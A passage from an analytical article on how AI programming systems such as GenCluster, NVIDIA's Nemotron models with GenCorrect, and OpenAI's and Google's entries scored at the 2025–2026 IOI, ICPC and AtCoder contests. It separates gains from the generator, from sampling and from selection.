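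The tournament still made mistakes. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program in the pool was in one of the top 50 clusters. This figure overstates the system's success, because all the subtasks of a problem share the same 50 submissions. Playing more than ten matches per cluster helped little. Using more test inputs made the clusters purer but also more numerous, so the right one was harder to find.

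GenCluster scored 332 with 50 samples per subtask and 447 with 5,000. A larger pool doesn't improve random selection, so the random score of 300 is a rough baseline for both sizes. Over that baseline, the selector added about 32 points with the small pool and 147 with the large one. The score under perfect selection rose by even more, so the selection gap widened.

Samadi and colleagues also tried three other open models: the smaller gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Even with perfect selection from 5,000 samples per subtask, none of the three would have won gold. GenCluster's medal therefore depended on a good enough generator. GenCluster also used about 7.3 billion tokens to generate the programs and as many again to run the tournament.

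### What training the generator added

Ficek and colleagues started with Nemotron-3-Nano, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They fine-tuned it on 1.2 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives its scores on the 2025 IOI. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would get by taking the best result on each subtask from 200 samples.

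| Small model | One sample | Perfect selection from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 130 | 272 |
| After fine-tuning | 280 | not given |
| After fine-tuning and RL | 291 | 461 |

A single sample from the fine-tuned model earned 280 points on average. Perfect selection from 200 of the starting model's samples would have earned 272, so no selector could have made up for the missing fine-tuning at that pool size.

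But the comparison does not prove that the trained model writes programs the starting model could never have produced, because it covers only 200 samples. The starting model's score under perfect selection rose an average of 62 points with each tenfold increase in samples. At that rate, it would reach 461 at about 230,000 samples per problem, which is fewer than AlphaCode drew. The trend might well flatten before then, and a real selector would capture only part of the gain.

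Training and sampling produced gains of similar size, and each helped somewhat more when combined with the other. Training added 161 points to a single sample and 189 to the best of 200. Going from one sample to 200 added 142 points before training and 170 after it.

### Why RL's eleven points are misleading

Fine-tuning accounted for 150 of the 161 points that training added to the single-sample score, and RL for the other 11. Fine-tuning also produced most of the gain on the other tests. The share of 2025 ICPC World Finals problems solved with one sample rose from 16.9% to 47.3% after fine-tuning and to 51.0% after RL. On *LiveCodeBench Pro*, it rose from 17.6% to 70.7% and then to 71.6%.

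The worked solutions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strong reasoning model that scored 332 on the IOI problems with one sample. As with the small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuning probably passed on some of what the teacher had learned through RL, so we can't credit the 150 points to imitation alone or conclude that RL hardly matters.

The starting model had also already been through some RL. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe another model built from the same pre-trained network, and they reuse data from the RL that NVIDIA had already applied to Nemotron-3-Nano. The score of 130 therefore belongs to a general-purpose model that was not trained only to imitate human text.

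Ficek and colleagues' own RL run was short. They kept the model from step 39, and each step used 16 samples for each of 64 problems, so the model had been trained on about 40,000 programs. Those steps covered at most 2,496 of the 2,847 problems in the training set, so the run ended before one full pass. By comparison, fine-tuning used 3.6 million worked solutions, counting repeats.

They suggest two further reasons for the small gain. The model could learn only from problems on which some of its 16 samples passed and others failed. And an answer could be as long as 255,000 tokens but received a single reward at the end, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the answer had helped. When they applied RL directly to the starting model, without fine-tuning it first, 30 steps of RL raised its IOI score from 130 to about 149.

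The fine-tuning result is evidence that imitation can produce a strong generator when the examples are good enough. AlphaCode learned by predicting people's solutions one token at a time. Nemotron learned in much the same way, but its examples came from a model that was a stronger programmer and wrote out its reasoning. Nemotron came within 41 points of this teacher on the IOI and slightly outscored it on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, with 71.6% against 69.5%. Because no person wrote Nemotron's examples, the result provides little evidence about how far imitating people would go.

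The larger model in the study, Nemotron-3-Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Fine-tuning on about 478,000 worked solutions raised its single-sample score from 273 to 304. Ficek and colleagues lacked the resources to apply RL to it for this project, but the version they started from had already been trained using RL with automatically checked rewards, so the model is not an example of a strong system built without RL.

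### Five rounds with the judge

At contest time, both models used a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model wrote up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submitted ten of them. The total for each problem was up to 1,000 programs and 50 submissions, the maximum the IOI allows.

To choose the ten, the system first picks one program with a simple ranking rule. It then repeatedly adds the program that is least like those already chosen,

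c_next = the program c that maximises min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)],

where C is the set already chosen and sim measures how many short runs of tokens two programs share. Suppose the system has chosen program A, and B and C have similarities to it of 0.9 and 0.3. It will take C next. Once it has ten programs, it assigns every other program to the most similar of them and submits the best-ranked program from each group.

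GenCorrect's selector is crude. Its ranking rule checks whether a program compiles, has the usual parts of a complete C++ program and is reasonably long. Unlike AlphaCode's selector, it never runs the programs on test inputs, so GenCorrect might submit two programs for "Backspace" that look different but use the same wrong rule.

The next attempt then relies mainly on the judge's scores. Its prompt contains the best score so far on each subtask and a few earlier programs, chosen to cover different subtasks. The model is told to concentrate on one subtask that still has points left, and it may borrow from the earlier programs or start again. Ficek and colleagues had also prepared both models for this by fine-tuning them partly on worked solutions in which the teacher improved an existing program.

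The 2025 IOI results show how much the rounds added.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 291 | 304 |
| First round: 200 samples, 10 submissions | 361 | 344 |
| Five rounds: 1,000 samples, 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |
| Perfect selection from 200 independent samples | 461 | 505 |

After the first round, the small model scored 100 points less than perfect selection would have, and the large model 161 points less. After five rounds, both scored about as much as a perfect selector would have with 200 independent samples. The large model passed the gold threshold in the third round and the small model in the fourth.

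Revision can't be credited with the whole rise after the first round, because the later rounds also added 800 samples and 40 submissions. Drawing 1,000 independent samples and submitting 50 of them would have raised the score too. Ficek and colleagues did not report that comparison, so we can't tell how much the feedback itself contributed. The scores show that a system with a poor selector can close most of its selection gap if the judge reports which subtasks each program solved, but they don't show that revision produced solutions that independent sampling could not have found.

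GenCorrect helped less on the ICPC problems, raising the number solved from 8.6 to 9.4 for the small model and from 9.0 to 9.6 for the large one. Solving nine matched the fourth-placed team, which won gold. The large model stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's pass-or-fail verdict gives the model less information. A single verdict carries at most one bit, while separate verdicts on six subtasks can carry up to six. The models may also have run out of problems they could solve, since only about three of the 12 remained.

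### Rounds of forty candidates

Yang and colleagues' system also feeds the judge's scores back to the model. Their model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, is the same size as the small model in Ficek and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned it on several models' answers, including gpt-oss's solutions to programming problems. Where tests were available, they kept only the solutions that passed, so they used selection to build the training data. They then applied RL in stages, one of them on 3,500 hard programming problems, which they chose by discarding every problem that gpt-oss solved in all eight attempts.

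For each IOI subtask, the system ran up to 50 rounds. In each round, the model read the earlier submissions, the judge's verdicts on them, and what had worked on other subtasks of the same problem, then wrote 40 candidate programs. The system scored 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI, less than one point above the gold threshold. On a problem that gives more points for better heuristics, it scored more than 86 out of 100 within five rounds.

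Yang and colleagues add that the system could reach 507.66 points within 5,000 samples. At 40 samples per round, 5,000 samples would take 125 rounds, so the higher score apparently requires exceeding the 50-round limit.

We can compare the three small or medium-sized open systems using single-sample scores that Ficek and colleagues measured with one set-up.

| System | One sample | Samples at contest time | Final score |
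|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster with gpt-oss | 244 | 5,000 per subtask | 447 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 223 | up to 2,000 per subtask | 439 |
| Small model with GenCorrect | 291 | 1,000 per problem | 468 |

The methods used at contest time added between 177 and 216 points to each generator's single-sample score. GenCluster gained 203 points without revising any programs, but it sampled 195,000 of them, compared with 6,000 for GenCorrect. This suggests that feedback can replace a great deal of sampling. However, GenCorrect started with the best generator, so the true saving may be smaller than the ratio of 32 to 1 implies.

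At the 2025 ICPC, Yang and colleagues relied more on brute force, generating up to 1,000 programs per problem, filtering them lightly and submitting them until one passed. The system solved ten of the 12 problems, which they equate with fourth place and a gold medal. Eight of the ten took at most 100 submissions each, and the other two took more. A human team would not submit a hundred programs for one problem, and the system might have solved several fewer problems under a cap of ten submissions like AlphaCode's.

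### The 2026 IOI

Ficek and colleagues built a version of the large model for the 2026 IOI, replacing its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the stronger GLM-5.2. This raised the model's single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 304 to 356.

They then gave up most of that improvement for speed. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made it 3.7 times as fast but reduced its score by 39 points, to 317. The extra samples might have made up for this loss. The earlier large model gained 201 points between one sample and perfect selection from 200, or about 87 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 3.7 times as many samples would add about 50 points, though the estimate is rough and the gain would be smaller with an imperfect selector. The contest also lasted only five hours a day, and the slower model could not have produced such large pools in time.

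The first four rounds followed the usual GenCorrect procedure. In the fifth, the model wrote 1,000 candidate programs per problem, and the system used a better selector, adapted from GenCluster. The model also wrote programs to generate and check test inputs, and the system ran every candidate on 100 valid inputs. The system then ranked the candidates with a scoring script written by the model and submitted the top ten.

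The system scored 535.4 out of 600. Gold required 361.12, and the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives. Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, with no internet access and the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants, but the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. The result therefore rests on NVIDIA's account.

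The contestants each worked alone, while the system ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's latest chips at once. Ficek and colleagues accept that the comparison is equal in time and submissions but not in resources.

In five runs on the same problems after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is within that range, so it provides little evidence that the larger final pool and better selector helped. The standard version's average was higher than the score of Xu, the best human, but its lowest score would have lost to him.

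The choice of problems may also have mattered. In 2025 the large model's 502 would have been 89 points behind the top human score of 591.23. In 2026 the top human score fell by 93 points and the gold threshold by 77, but NVIDIA's average rose by about 20. The new teacher probably explains some of that rise. Even so, the system overtook the best human in a year when the problems were harder for people but not for the system. Ficek and colleagues published no single-sample score for the 2026 problems, so we can't divide the 535.4 points between generator and selection as we can for 2025.

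### OpenAI and Google in 2025

According to the scoreboard that Samadi and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's system scored 533.29 at the 2025 IOI, which would have placed it sixth. GenCluster scored 447, which would have placed it 26th. OpenAI's lead came from four problems, on each of which it scored between 17 and 43 points more. GenCluster scored higher on another problem, 87.66 to 75.29.

The year before, o1-ioi had finished at the 49th percentile. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports the rise to the 98th, along with OpenAI's statement that it did not train its systems specifically for each competition. If so, the improvement came from general-purpose models and whatever OpenAI built around them. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI has disclosed neither its computing budget nor its method. Without knowing how many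 samples OpenAI drew or how a single sample scored, we cannot calculate how much of the improvement came from the generator.

About a month later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, enough to have won the contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*).

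According to The Decoder, OpenAI used an ensemble of general reasoning models, in which GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. Those could have been nine choices from a fixed pool or nine successive revisions, and what the result shows about selection depends on which. Either way, the system made far fewer attempts on its hardest problem than Nemotron-Cascade 2 made on two of its ten, so it must have had better candidates, a better selector, or both.

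Less is known about Google's method. SQ Magazine (2025) describes several Gemini agents that worked on the problems independently, ran code and refined their solutions over several steps. If this secondhand description is right, Google combined independent sampling with revision. The description does not give the number of agents or explain how the system chose among their answers.

### The 2026 AtCoder finals

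In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan. It faced 12 of the world's best competitive programmers in the seven-hour algorithm contest, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI sponsored the event.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, and the rules for judging them. The judge tested each program fully during the contest, and a wrong attempt added five minutes to a penalty used only to break ties. Everyone could therefore revise their programs in response to the judge with little effect on their rank.

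OpenAI's system solved all five problems for the maximum of 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, which corresponds to solving A, B and D. No human solved C or E. The system failed repeatedly on D and E during the first two hours, then solved D after about three hours and E last. The Decoder quotes Psyho, a leading contestant, as saying that AI systems are no longer limited to either finding an answer quickly or being helpless.

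When a system solves a problem after hours of failure, we can't tell from the timing whether it learned from its mistakes or just kept drawing independent samples. If each hour of independent sampling had a 30% chance of solving the problem, the system would fail for at least two hours about half the time.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that the system was a model with a small harness, the software that decides what to run and what to do with the results, to scale up computing at test time. He compared the model to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. His description suggests that the system's performance came mostly from the generator, but even a small harness can draw thousands of samples and choose among them. These accounts don't give the number of samples or the selection rule. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved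 most of these problems six months earlier. The generator had presumably improved in that time, and the harness may have too.

OpenAI's system also won the heuristic division, where entrants try to get the highest score on an open-ended task instead of finding an exact answer. A year earlier, its predecessor had led for much of a ten-hour contest before the contestant Psyho overtook it. Selection is often easier in heuristic contests because an entrant can usually estimate a program's score by running it on generated inputs. Sakana AI says its ALE-Agent beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest using several leading models and a large amount of computation during the contest.

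AtCoder does not allow ordinary entrants in its longer heuristic contests to have AI automatically produce many outputs and then select among them by score or execution results, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). In July 2026 AtCoder was considering separate divisions for people working with and without AI.

The next major test on new problems could come at the 2026 ICPC World Finals, scheduled for 15 to 20 November in Dubai. A final score alone would again not show how much the generator and the selector each contributed. To separate their contributions, a developer would need to publish the score of one sample, the score of perfect selection from the pool, and the number of submissions, as NVIDIA did for the 2025 IOI.
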